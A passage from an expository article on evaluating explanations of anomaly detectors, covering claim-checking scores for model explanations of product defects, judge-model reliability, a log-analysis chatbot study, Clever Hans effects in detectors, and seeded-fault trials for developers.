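3. A fixed rule compares these claims with the dataset's annotation. The verdict and the type have to match, and at least one of the claimed squares has to overlap the marked defect.
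4. The rule turns the results into two scores, called faithfulness and completeness.

The small language model in step 2 receives neither the photograph nor the annotation, so it can't use the correct answer to fill in something the text left out.

For a defective product, let $v$ be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $w$ be the number of wrong details and $c$ the number of correct ones, counting only type and location. With the weights that Wang and colleagues chose, the scores are

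$$F = v \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w = 0 \\ 0.5 & \text{if } w = 1 \\ 0.25 & \text{if } w = 2 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad C = v\,(0.5 + 0.25\,c)$$

For a flawless product, both scores equal $v$. Here is how the rule would score five answers about a metal plate with a scratch at the top left.

| Answer | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, a scratch at the top left. | 1 | 1 |
| Yes, there is a defect. | 1 | 0.5 |
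| Yes, a dent at the top left. | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Yes, a dent at the bottom right. | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| No, there is no defect. | 0 | 0 |

The second answer gets full marks for faithfulness because it contains nothing false. The third gets only half marks, although it helps an inspector more because it gives the right place to look. If faithfulness were the only score, developers could improve it by training a model to leave out details. If completeness were the only score, they could improve it by training the model to guess, because a wrong detail would lower the score no more than a missing one.

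Of the tested models, AnomalyGPT ranked first for faithfulness across the full set of explanations, largely because its template-like answers rarely included a checkable detail that was wrong. They often stated the number of defects, but the rule doesn't cover that.

### Eleven models and two raters

Wang and colleagues applied the method to 11,586 explanations from 11 models. Five of the models were built for anomaly detection: AnomalyGPT, AnomalyR1 and three versions of AnomalyThink. The other six were general-purpose: Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3-8B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

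The specialised models averaged 0.503 for faithfulness and 0.543 for completeness, against 0.439 and 0.514 for the general-purpose ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. All 11 models had trouble with "logical" anomalies, such as missing or misplaced parts. Their completeness scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.49 on the dataset that includes these, and from 0.50 to 0.75 on a dataset of physical flaws.

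These averages don't show how often a model makes each kind of error. A faithfulness score of 0.5 could come from a model that gets half its verdicts wrong and everything else right, or from one that gets every verdict right but always adds one wrong detail. The first model would be far more dangerous to an inspector. Wang and colleagues don't separately report how often each model gets the verdict, type and location wrong, although their method produces the information to do so.

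The extraction step makes some errors. In a test based on 150 explanations, the small language model detected a changed defect type every time and a changed location 93.9% of the time. When an answer said only that there was a defect, the model was right in 82.7% of cases. In the rest, it recorded a detail that the answer didn't contain.

To check the automatic scores, two experts rated 440 of the explanations for faithfulness without knowing which model had written them. The scores had rank correlations of 0.940 and 0.935 with the two experts' ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The experts also rated 220 explanations for completeness, and the correlations were 0.890 and 0.826.

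The faithfulness result is less impressive than it looks. Half of the 440 explanations were about flawless products, for which only the verdict matters. A version of the method that ignored the flaw's type and location still reached 0.871. On physical flaws alone, the full method's correlation with the experts' average rating was 0.715.

Both experts also co-wrote the study, and their instructions closely resembled the automatic rule. For example, the instructions and the rule both counted a location as right if it overlapped the marked defect at all. The agreement is good evidence that the program applies the rule as a careful person would, but not that factory inspectors would choose the same rule.

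### Truth to the photograph

In this study, an explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the photograph, whether or not it reflects what the detector computed. Suppose an image model calls the metal plate defective because of a glare that often appeared in its training photographs of defective plates, but then describes the defect as the scratch. The explanation gets full marks on both scores, although the scratch did not affect the verdict.

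A replacement test, with the scratch edited out of the photograph, could reveal this.

The method doesn't check causes either. The experts had instructions not to count speculation about causes or consequences as an invented detail, so an explanation could attribute the scratch to a worn conveyor belt without losing a point. The annotation contains only the label, the type and the region, so the experts couldn't have used it to verify a cause.

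### Invented causes for unusual days

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, studied unsupported causes directly. They used mood reports from US college students and data from the students' phones and other devices. They counted a day as unusual if activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average, and found 829 such days in three datasets.

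Three language models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, explained each day under six conditions, which combined three amounts of evidence with two prompts. The smallest amount of evidence covered activity, sleep and mood. The next added signals such as phone use and conversation, and the largest added context such as location or the academic calendar. The open prompt asked what might have caused the unusual day. The strict prompt told the model to use only the listed evidence, acknowledge missing data and separate observations from interpretations. The models produced 14,922 explanations in total.

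Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation, using the same evidence. Each "yes" marked a way the explanation went beyond the evidence. Three of the questions covered unsupported causes, associations treated as causes, and mechanisms that nobody could observe in the data.

With the open prompt, the judge answered "yes" to 39.4% of the causal questions for the StudentLife dataset, 32.5% for CollegeExperience and 29.5% for GLOBEM. The share of explanations with at least one such problem is at least as high and could be much higher. For example, the average would be 33% whether one explanation in three had all three problems or every explanation had exactly one.

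Other problems were less common. The judge answered "yes" to about a quarter of the questions on overconfidence and about a fifth of those on unsupported diagnoses, such as distress or illness. It found almost no mistakes about the order of events. The typical explanation described the day correctly and then added a cause. In one, a student's mood score had fallen from 3 to 2 to 1 over three days. GPT-5-nano reported the fall accurately but then gave reasons for it that weren't in the data, and the judge flagged 7 of the 16 items.

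An unsupported cause may still be true. The student may well have been stressed, but the researchers had no way to find out. The prompt also asked for possible causes, and the judge could flag cautious suggestions as well as firm assertions. The figures therefore measure how often the models went beyond their evidence, whether or not they were right.

One day that the researchers had classed as poor sleep was recorded as having 25.67 hours of sleep. The most likely explanation is a recording or processing fault, but GPT-5-nano generated possible reasons for the sleep pattern instead. None of the 16 questions covers whether a reading is possible.

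### More evidence and stricter prompts

The strict prompt reduced the average share of flagged items from 16.8% to 9.8% for StudentLife, from 13.9% to 8.3% for GLOBEM and from 14.2% to 9.0% for CollegeExperience. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5-nano, whose share fell by about 60% in all three datasets. Qwen's share fell by 6% to 18%.

Giving the models more evidence had less consistent effects. With the open prompt, the average for StudentLife stayed at about 17%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that details such as classes and deadlines gave the models more material for plausible stories without establishing a cause. For GLOBEM, the effects depended heavily on the model.

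| Model | Open prompt, least evidence | Open prompt, most evidence | Strict prompt, least evidence | Strict prompt, most evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.3% | 1.6% | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7% | 14.4% | 14.8% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.3% | 21.5% | 6.4% | 8.9% |

Llama's very low share with the most evidence may mean that the model became more careful, or that it said very little. The audit doesn't measure completeness, so an answer that only repeated the readings would get a perfect score, much like the bare "yes" about the metal plate.

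The strict prompt didn't always prevent invented causes. In one case, Llama's output included a statement that the reason for a student's inactivity couldn't be determined, followed by possible interpretations. The judge flagged 5 of the 16 items. Hedging a claim about stress with "may" or "could" doesn't supply evidence of stress.

### Language models as judges

These results depend on the judge model being right. Two of the researchers separately reviewed 100 of the explanations and agreed in 75% of cases on whether there was any overreach, but Zhu and colleagues don't report comparing these reviews with the judge's. Random errors would largely average out over thousands of explanations, but a consistent bias wouldn't. For instance, a judge that treated cautious wording as a sign of good evidence would exaggerate the benefit of the strict prompt.

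Wang and colleagues did compare judge models with people. The table gives the correlation with the first expert's faithfulness ratings.

| Judge | What it received | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Photograph and a one-line instruction | 0.524 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Photograph with the defect marked, its type, detailed criteria | 0.864 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | The same, with the correct answer also in words | 0.946 |
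| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Photograph with the defect marked, its type, detailed criteria | 0.967 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The same as Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.967 |

The two Qwen rows differ only in how much of the answer the judge received, while the first row differs from the others in several ways. Detailed criteria also mattered. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated overall quality instead of using such criteria, their correlations fell to about 0.91, even though they also received the correct answer in words.

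The best judges can agree closely with experts when somebody has already marked the right answer. They did better than the claim-checking method, whose main advantage is cost. Claim checking costs about $0.06 per 1,000 explanations, compared with $8.85 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the judges' high correlations with experts don't carry over to new alerts, for which nobody has marked the right answer.

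Padín Torrente, Carneiro and Ortega-Fernández (2026), in *Toward Human-Centered Explainability*, used a judge model to evaluate explanations of cybersecurity alerts. In their system, an autoencoder flags network activity, and a language model turns the SHAP attributions into text, using validated expert knowledge contributed by human reviewers. The judge rated explanations from several language models against a rubric. When the smaller models received more of the expert context, their ratings improved significantly, which narrowed the gap with the larger models.

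Giving the language model SHAP's attributions makes its claims about the detector easier to check, because a reviewer can compare the two. If SHAP ranks packet size first but the text gives the port number as the main reason, the text contradicts the attributions. Text that matches the attributions can still be wrong about the detector if the attributions themselves are wrong.

Ratings may have improved because expert context made the explanations more accurate, or because it made them sound more like an expert's. A researcher could tell these effects apart by giving the judge some explanations that use the same expert language with the wrong attributions. A good judge should rate them much lower. The evaluation used only real attacks, so the ratings don't cover explanations of false alarms.

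A second judge model may not add much assurance. *Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu) compared how two cybersecurity experts and two language models rated 71 short explanations and justified their ratings. The models' justifications were more alike than the experts', which differed even when the experts gave the same rating. Models with similar justifications may also share mistakes, and matching ratings from a model and an expert don't prove that the ratings were based on the same things.

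### Thirteen users of a log-analysis chatbot

Asking users avoids the problems of judge models but introduces others. Balasubramanian, Kankanamge and colleagues (*AnomalyExplainerBot*, 2025) tested the log-analysis tool whose attention reports many users found too technical. In this tool, RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers trained on labelled log entries, flags the anomalies. GPT-4o writes replies describing the event, its severity, possible causes and recommended actions.

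The 13 users uploaded log files, read the explanations and filled in a questionnaire. Ten found the chatbot easy or very easy to use. Seven "somewhat" trusted its predictions and one had little trust in them. The paper gives the number who fully trusted them as two in one place and one in another. Seven either didn't use the visualisations or didn't find them useful, partly because the software timed out or displayed raw code.

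Only one of the 13 was a security analyst. Even if the group had been a random sample of the tool's intended users, seven out of 13 would be compatible with a true share from about 25% to 81%.

The trust ratings are also hard to interpret without knowing how much trust the tool deserved. In a test on 500 log entries, RoBERTa missed 2 of the 23 anomalies but raised no false alarms, so trusting its alerts "somewhat" may have been too little, though it could have been too much on unfamiliar logs. Balasubramanian and colleagues didn't record whether users accepted correct alerts and rejected wrong ones, or compare these users with people who saw the alerts without explanations. The questionnaire also couldn't identify explanations that users liked but that misled them, which the inspection study with Anomaly-OV did count.

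The reasons given for each anomaly were among the features users valued most. RoBERTa flagged the anomalies, but GPT-4o wrote the reasons, and the study didn't test whether those reasons accurately described the logs or why RoBERTa flagged each anomaly.

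## Finding detectors that are right for the wrong reasons

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin named Clever Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof, and a commission of experts apparently confirmed that he could. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how Pfungst found that Hans was reading cues in the questioner's posture. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. More questions from people who knew the answers would not have exposed this, because Hans would have kept answering correctly.

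In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that an image classifier relied on a watermark to identify horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs in a public image collection had this watermark in the lower left corner, and the classifier failed when the watermark was removed.

Anomaly detectors can also pick up on watermarks. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a one-class detector trained with horses as the anomalies and other photographs as normal data. Some of its heatmaps highlighted a watermark instead of the horse.

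### Why a good test result doesn't reveal it

Developers normally test a model on cases they held back from training. These usually come from the same collection, so they contain the same misleading cues.

A false cue can improve the test result. In an experiment with a supervised classifier, *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added a cough to every happy-sounding recording in a collection of emotional speech. The classifier's AUC for happy speech rose from 0.761 to 0.943. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by AUC would have picked the one trained on the recordings with added coughs.

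*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces such cues to two sources. Some exist in the world, such as the water behind most photographs of waterbirds. Others come from how people collected the data, for instance if only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Models often rely on these cues because they are easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant features. In one factory, a model predicted the quality of sheet metal from the production speed, which was irrelevant, instead of the forces applied to the metal.

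The labelled anomalies used to test detectors are also rarely varied enough, so a detector may do well on them and miss other kinds.

### Subtracting explanation accuracy from detection accuracy

Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) proposed a numerical score for finding suspicious detectors. They trained a density-based detector, an autoencoder and a deep one-class detector on product photographs from MVTec and on altered handwritten digits. In both datasets, the location of each anomaly is known.

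They made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the anomaly score and passes it back through the detector one layer at a time, dividing it among the inputs to each layer until it reaches the pixels. Then they calculated

$$\text{Clever Hans score} = \text{detection accuracy} - \text{explanation accuracy}$$

Detection accuracy is the AUC. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heatmap $h$ and the annotation $m$, which is 1 for defective pixels and 0 elsewhere:

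$$\cos(h, m) = \frac{\sum_i h_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

Kauffmann and colleagues multiply both by 100. A detector scores 0 if it finds every defect and its heatmaps match the annotations exactly. The closer the score is to 100, the more they suspect that the detector passed its test by using the wrong inputs.

The highest score in the study was 76.0, for the one-class detector on toothbrushes. Its detection accuracy was 96.4 but its explanation accuracy was only 20.4, and the score is the difference between them. The last column of this table is calculated the same way.

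| Detector and product | Detection accuracy | Clever Hans score | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class, toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| One-class, screw | 86.9 | 75.3 | 11.6 |
| Autoencoder, bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Density-based, wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| Density-based, zipper | 61.4 | 53.7 | 7.7 |

### Problems with the score

The two accuracies have different baselines. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 50 out of 100. If a defect covers a share $p$ of the image and a heatmap highlights a random share $q$ of the pixels with equal intensity, the cosine similarity is about $\sqrt{pq}$. For a defect that covers 4% of the image, which is typical of MVTec, highlighting a random 10% of the pixels gives about 6 out of 100, and highlighting every pixel equally gives 20.

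A detector that guesses, explained by a heatmap that is also useless, therefore has a Clever Hans score of 30 to 44, even though it doesn't detect anomalies well in the first place. The density-based detector comes close to this on zippers, where its AUC is only 61.4 but its Clever Hans score of 53.7 is its third highest on MVTec.

Measuring detection and explanation accuracy relative to chance separates the two cases. The toothbrush detector is 93% of the way from guessing to perfect detection, but its explanation accuracy is about what a uniform heatmap would get for a defect covering 4% of the image, so the mismatch remains. The zipper detector is only 23% of the way to perfect detection, which is too poor to make it a strong example of being right for the wrong reasons.

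A heatmap can also lose points without highlighting anything irrelevant. Suppose a stain covers 100 pixels and the detector needs only 25 of them to recognise it. A faithful heatmap highlights those 25 equally, and the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{25} \times \sqrt{100}} = 0.5$$

With perfect detection, the Clever Hans score is 50, although every highlighted pixel is part of the stain.

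A poor explainer can produce a large gap by itself. A detector with an AUC of 96 that relies entirely on the defect would have a gap of 6 if the explainer's heatmaps reached a similarity of 90, but 76 if they reached only 20. LRP makes approximations that could contribute to such a gap. For the autoencoder, it treats the rebuilt image as fixed, so each pixel's share is its own squared error, the kind of attribution Takeishi warned about.

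So a high score is a reason to examine a detector, but it doesn't establish what the detector relies on.

### Faults in the detector's structure

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that most of the faults they found came from how the detectors work, whereas the watermark was a fault in the data. They give a different reason for the faults in each family of detectors.

A density-based detector should compare a case with the most similar normal examples. But when images have thousands of pixels, the distances between them become nearly equal, and no example stands out as the closest. If the distances from a case to the $N$ training examples are close to their average $\bar d$, the detector's soft minimum simplifies to

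$$o(x) \approx \bar d - \frac{\log N}{\gamma} = \|x - \bar x\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly the nearest examples dominate and $\bar x$ is the average training image. The detector ends up measuring how far a case is from the average.

In a simplified example, each photograph of a wooden plank has three pixels. A dark stripe falls on either the first or the second pixel, so photographs of flawless planks have the values (10, 0, 0) or (0, 10, 0), equally often. A photograph of a plank with a hole has the values (10, 0, 4).

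| Compared with | Difference | Score | Hole's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most similar flawless plank, (10, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4) | 16 | 100% |
| The average plank, (5, 5, 0) | (5, −5, 4) | 25 + 25 + 16 = 66 | 24% |

The real detector's heatmaps had the same pattern. The stripes in the wood dominated, and the small holes contributed much less.

Every flawless plank in the example scores 50, and the plank with the hole scores 66, so the AUC is a perfect 100. The explanation accuracy is 41, which makes the Clever Hans score 59. But the stripes add the same 50 to every plank, so only the hole makes the defective one rank higher. The heatmap explains the whole score, whereas the AUC depends on the differences between scores. Subtracting a flawless plank's heatmap from the defective plank's would leave only the hole.

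The stripes can still cause trouble later. If something changes the way they look, the scores will change even though the planks haven't.

An autoencoder works only if it reconstructs the anomalous parts of an input worse than the normal parts. In a photograph of a bottle with a large contamination at its centre, an autoencoder reconstructed the contamination better than some ordinary fine detail at the bottle's edge, so the heatmap highlighted the edge. For handwritten digits whose white interior had turned black, the heatmap highlighted only the outlines.

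*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can even perfectly reconstruct anomalies that lie far from all normal data. The detector with two temperature sensors does this with the readings (40, 40), because nothing limits the temperatures at which it treats matching readings as normal. Researchers still know too little about when such failures occur, according to *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026).

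The deep one-class detector converts an image into features before measuring anything. For the product photographs, Kauffmann and colleagues took those features from a network trained to classify ordinary images. Such a network learns to ignore differences that don't affect the class, such as the lighting in a photograph of a dog, but an anomaly may consist of exactly those differences. Suppose one feature reproduces the first of two readings in full, another reproduces only a tenth of the second, and the score adds up the squared departures in the features. A departure of 2 in the first reading then adds 4 to the score, while a departure of 10 in the second adds 1. On photographs of zippers, the detector responded mostly to the border between the fabric and the white background, and much less to the gap where the zipper had come open.

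If the explanations are right, more data of the same kind wouldn't fix these faults. But the evidence for the explanations consists of derivations and examples. An experiment that varied the amount of training data would test this more directly.

### Combining three flawed detectors

Since the three detectors have different weaknesses, Kauffmann and colleagues also tried averaging them. They standardized each detector's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the training data, then used the average as a new anomaly score. On MVTec, the combined detector had a lower AUC than the one-class detector but also a lower Clever Hans score. Considering both measures, they rank the combined detector first.

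The Clever Hans score is biased towards the combination for two reasons. The formula starts from the AUC, so the score improves when a detector gets worse but its heatmaps stay the same. Averaging three heatmaps also spreads the highlighting over more of the image, which can raise the explanation accuracy even if no single detector has improved. For a defect covering 4% of the image, a uniform heatmap has an explanation accuracy of 20, while one that highlights only the wrong area has 0. Kauffmann and colleagues expect the combination to perform better on new data, but they didn't test this.

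### High frequencies in product photographs

A follow-up study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), did run such a test on D2Neighbors, a simple detector that scores an image by its squared distance from similar training images. A journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

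D2Neighbors did surprisingly well on five of the 15 MVTec products: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Its F1 was above 0.9 before rounding on each of them. F1 combines precision, the share of alerts that are real, with recall, the share of defects that the detector catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The researchers kept only these five products, which makes sense when looking for detectors that perform well despite a hidden flaw, but the averages don't describe the other ten products.

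Ordinary heatmaps were mostly reassuring. The largest contributions came from pixels in the actual defects, with a smaller but noticeable amount from the background. To find out what the background was contributing, the researchers explained the score in terms of frequencies instead of single pixels. Low frequencies are broad patterns, such as one side of a picture being darker than the other, and high frequencies are fine ones, such as neighbouring pixels that alternate between light and dark. A standard conversion, the discrete cosine transform, rewrites an image as a sum of such patterns $v_k$ without losing anything. The squared distance between a new image $x$ and a training image $u$ then splits into one part per frequency:

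$$\|x - u\|^2 = \sum_k \big(v_k^\top (x - u)\big)^2$$

In the wood example, the two stripe pixels differ from the average plank by (5, −5). Any difference across two pixels can be split into two patterns, one in which the pixels change together and one in which they change in opposite directions. The first pattern contributes 0 and the second, which is the high-frequency one, contributes 50, so the stripes' whole contribution is high-frequency.

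D2Neighbors used a wide range of frequencies, but the defects appeared mostly in the middle of that range. The high frequencies contained the bottle's edge, printing on the capsules, specks on the pills, stripes in the wood and the individual bristles of the toothbrushes, none of which usually indicates a defect.

### Changing the way images are resized

If D2Neighbors relies on irrelevant high frequencies, removing them should disrupt it. The researchers tested this by changing how they shrank the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, which a factory might also do without much thought. Their first method was crude, keeping some pixels and discarding the rest. The new one used antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels and so removes fine noise. The new images were of better quality and showed the same products.

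The average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%. F1 fell most for wood, from 0.93 to 0.67, and least for pills, from 0.92 to 0.91.

The three-pixel planks show how a better image can hide a defect. Suppose the cut-off is 58, between the flawless score of 50 and the defective score of 66. Blending softens the stripes from (10, 0) to (8, 2) but leaves the hole at 4. Compared with the average plank, the differences are now (3, −3, 4), and the score is

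$$9 + 9 + 16 = 34$$

The detector raises no alert, although the hole is as deep as before. The stripes had contributed most of the score needed to reach the cut-off.

The resizing test is stronger evidence than the heatmaps because it needs only the detector's alerts on the same products before and after the change, while a heatmap depends on the choice of explainer. The test could also have shown the opposite result, since the detector's F1 should have stayed near 0.92 if it had relied only on the defects.

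The researchers also varied how D2Neighbors measures distance. Suppose a defect changes one pixel by 10, and noise changes 100 other pixels by 1 each. If the detector adds up the plain differences, the defect contributes 10 out of 110, or 9%. With squared differences it contributes 50%, and with fourth powers 99%. If widespread noise is the problem, the new resizing method should harm the version with plain differences most and the version with fourth powers least. The table below shows this order.

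### What the repair shows

To repair the detectors, the researchers blurred every image before training and before use. The blur removes high frequencies, so the detector can't learn to depend on them. The researchers also tried blurring with PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that uses a pretrained network to compare small patches of an image with patches from flawless products. The table gives average F1 for the five products.

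| Detector | Old resizing | New resizing | Old resizing, with blur | New resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, plain differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The repair helps to rule out another explanation for the missed defects, that antialiasing made them too faint to find. PatchCore's F1 on toothbrushes fell from 0.89 to 0.64, and the researchers suggest that the smoothing hid thin bent bristles, which are defects. But with blur added on top of the new resizing method, PatchCore reached 0.98 on toothbrushes, so the blurred images must still have contained enough information to find the defects.

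A second explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that the cut-off was outdated, because the researchers changed the resizing method but kept the same detector and cut-off. In the wood example, a softened flawless plank scores 18 and the softened defective one 34, so the ranking is still perfect and a new cut-off of 26 would catch the hole. F1 and the share of missed defects both depend on the cut-off, so we can't tell from them how much of the damage came from an outdated cut-off and how much from a worse ranking. The AUC before and after the change would have helped separate the two. A factory that doesn't know its images have changed would miss the defects either way, but one that does know might only need to recalibrate.

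Blurring also makes images from the two resizing methods more alike, so it was bound to reduce the effect of switching between them. PatchCore's F1 rose from 0.92 to 0.97 with no change in resizing, which is better evidence that blurring improves a detector.

### Hazelnuts and screws

*Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* examined whether a detector raised individual alerts for the wrong reasons. The detector is a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder trained together with a second network that is trained to distinguish rebuilt images from real ones. It learned from flawless MVTec photographs of hazelnuts and screws.

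| Product | Defective, flagged | Defective, missed | Flawless, passed | Flawless, flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazelnut | 62 | 8 | 37 | 3 | 90% |
| Screw | 97 | 22 | 31 | 10 | 80% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same photographs. The 80% for screws is also only six percentage points better than flagging every screw, which would have been right 74% of the time.

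The researchers explained the defective cases with LIME and SHAP, compared the highlighted regions with the marked defects, and inspected the poor matches by eye. For one hazelnut with a cut in its shell, both explainers instead highlighted the top of the nut, which the detector had rebuilt badly. The researchers also show four correctly flagged screws whose highest attributions lay in undamaged areas. On one of these, both explainers gave low scores to the damaged thread. In the opposite case, the detector passed a cracked hazelnut as flawless although the explainers located the crack.

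The researchers conclude that "in many cases" the detector flagged products for wrong or misleading reasons, but they don't give a count. LIME itself caused some of the mismatches between the highlighted area and the defect, because it divides a photograph into segments and can only highlight whole ones. For a hazelnut with a small hole, it highlighted the border of the nut. When the researchers drew the segments around the known defect, LIME located the hole better with the same detector.

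LIME and SHAP also explained a different quantity from the one that triggers alerts. The detector raises an alert when the largest difference at any single pixel exceeds the cut-off, but LIME and SHAP explained the average squared difference over the whole image. Suppose one pixel in a damaged thread differs by 100, and 400 pixels along the edge of the screw differ by 20 each. The damaged pixel alone sets the anomaly score. But the squared differences are 10,000 for that pixel and 160,000 for the edge, so a faithful explanation of the average would attribute 94% of it to the edge. The detector would then seem to have flagged the screw because of its edge, even though it had correctly responded to the damaged thread.

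For this detector, a developer could get a better answer without any explainer by looking up which pixel had the largest difference.

### Inspect, form a hypothesis, change the input, measure again

The zipper detector from 2020 illustrates the whole procedure. The first step is to look at explanations for many products, including flawless ones, because a region that contributes equally to every score can't explain why defective products rank higher. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes tools that cluster the explanations for a whole dataset so that an unusual group, such as images with a watermark, stands out.

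A detector can still be right for the wrong reasons even if nothing suspicious turns up at this stage. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), researchers planted coloured artefacts in a classifier's training images and then clustered its explanations. For one class, the classifier tended to follow the artefact, but the clusters didn't reveal this. For another, the clusters separated clearly although the artefact had comparatively little effect on the predictions.

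The next step is to turn a vague suspicion, such as "the heatmap looks odd," into a prediction that could fail, such as "the detector relies on the border between the fabric and the background, not on the open zipper." A developer can test this prediction by editing photographs of defective zippers in two ways.

| Change to the photograph | If the detector relies on the opening | If it relies on the border |
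|---|---|---|
| Close the zipper and leave the border alone | Score falls to normal | Score stays high |
| Keep the zipper open and copy in the border of a flawless one | Score stays high | Score falls to normal |

Testing both sides is worthwhile because the detector may use both. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a medical example of the first kind of change. Covering the lungs in chest X-rays made no difference to how well some classifiers recognised COVID-19, so they can't have needed the lungs. Identifying what they used instead would take the second kind of change.

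As in the replacement tests, the edits themselves can make a photograph look unusual. The developer should therefore also make edits of the same size in places that shouldn't matter, and make all the edits to photographs of flawless zippers too.

The last step is to run the full test again, recording the AUC and the number of missed defects and false alarms at the old cut-off. If the AUC stays about the same but missed defects increase, a new cut-off may be enough. If both get worse, the detector needs repair, and the developer then has to repeat the measurements on both the original and the changed images.

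The 2024 study includes a repair that removed too much of a model. A classifier built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, relied on printed logos to sort photographs of trucks. Adding a logo to every photograph lowered its accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. The researchers then removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. With ten of these parts removed, the accuracy was 85.0% with or without the logo. With 20 removed, the logo still made no difference, but the accuracy fell to 81.2%.

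## Testing whether explanations help developers find faults

Researchers who specialise in explanations used them to uncover the watermark and the zipper's border. A seeded-fault trial can test whether ordinary developers could do the same. Researchers plant a known fault in a detector, give the detector to developers with or without explanations, and count how many in each group find the fault.

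### A trial with a planted fault

Some of the developers should get a sound detector. Suppose 80 developers each examine one detector, in four groups of 20.

| | Found the planted fault | Accused a sound detector |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| With explanations | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

With explanations, six more developers found the fault, but eight more reported a fault that didn't exist. A trial with only faulty detectors would have missed these false reports and made the explanations look clearly helpful. Trials should also require developers to name the fault or propose a repair, because anyone who always answers "faulty" would be right half the time.

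The average time developers take to find a fault can rise even when explanations help them. Suppose the eight who succeeded without explanations took 20 minutes each. With explanations, those eight take 15 minutes each, and six more who would otherwise have given up take 40. The average among those who succeed rises from 20 minutes to 26, although nobody is worse off. Reporting how many developers have found the fault after 15, 20 and 40 minutes is better because it shows both improvements.

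Another group should get placebo explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people learned to predict an image classifier's outputs. Some saw heatmaps that highlighted whatever stood out in the picture and were unrelated to the classifier. These heatmaps made their predictions worse than those of people who saw no explanation.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to score the repair itself. They plan to plant faults in reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error, and have a language model debug them with the help of different explainers. The score is

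$$\text{repair score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{sound}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

where $P$ is the agent's performance, and scores outside the range from 0 to 1 count as 0 or 1. The same formula would work for an anomaly detector. If a fault lowers the AUC from 0.90 to 0.70 and a repair brings it back to 0.85, the score is 0.75. If developers without explanations average 0.60, the explanation has added 0.15.

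Rachum and colleagues also plan to give one debugger a plain description of the fault. If that debugger can't repair the agent either, the difficulty is in repairing the fault rather than diagnosing it. They haven't run the benchmark yet, but they predict that at least one explainer will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

### Four faults and a single alert

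Developers usually start from one puzzling alert. How much its explanation can show depends on the fault.

| Fault | Effect on the detector | What the explanation of one alert could show |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies left in the training data | Similar anomalies get low scores | Nothing, because they raise no alert |
| A broken sensor | Alerts on healthy equipment | Perhaps the sensor, but often healthy sensors too |
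| A changed preprocessing step | Scores shift for many cases at once | Little, because the shift appears only in a comparison with earlier scores |
| An identifier that leaks the answer | Good test results for the wrong reason | The identifier, if it is one of the listed inputs |

Anomalies in the training data are the hardest to find this way. A developer would have to pick a missed case and ask why it looked normal. For a density-based detector, a list of the most similar training examples could show why, because the anomalies in the training data would be at the top.

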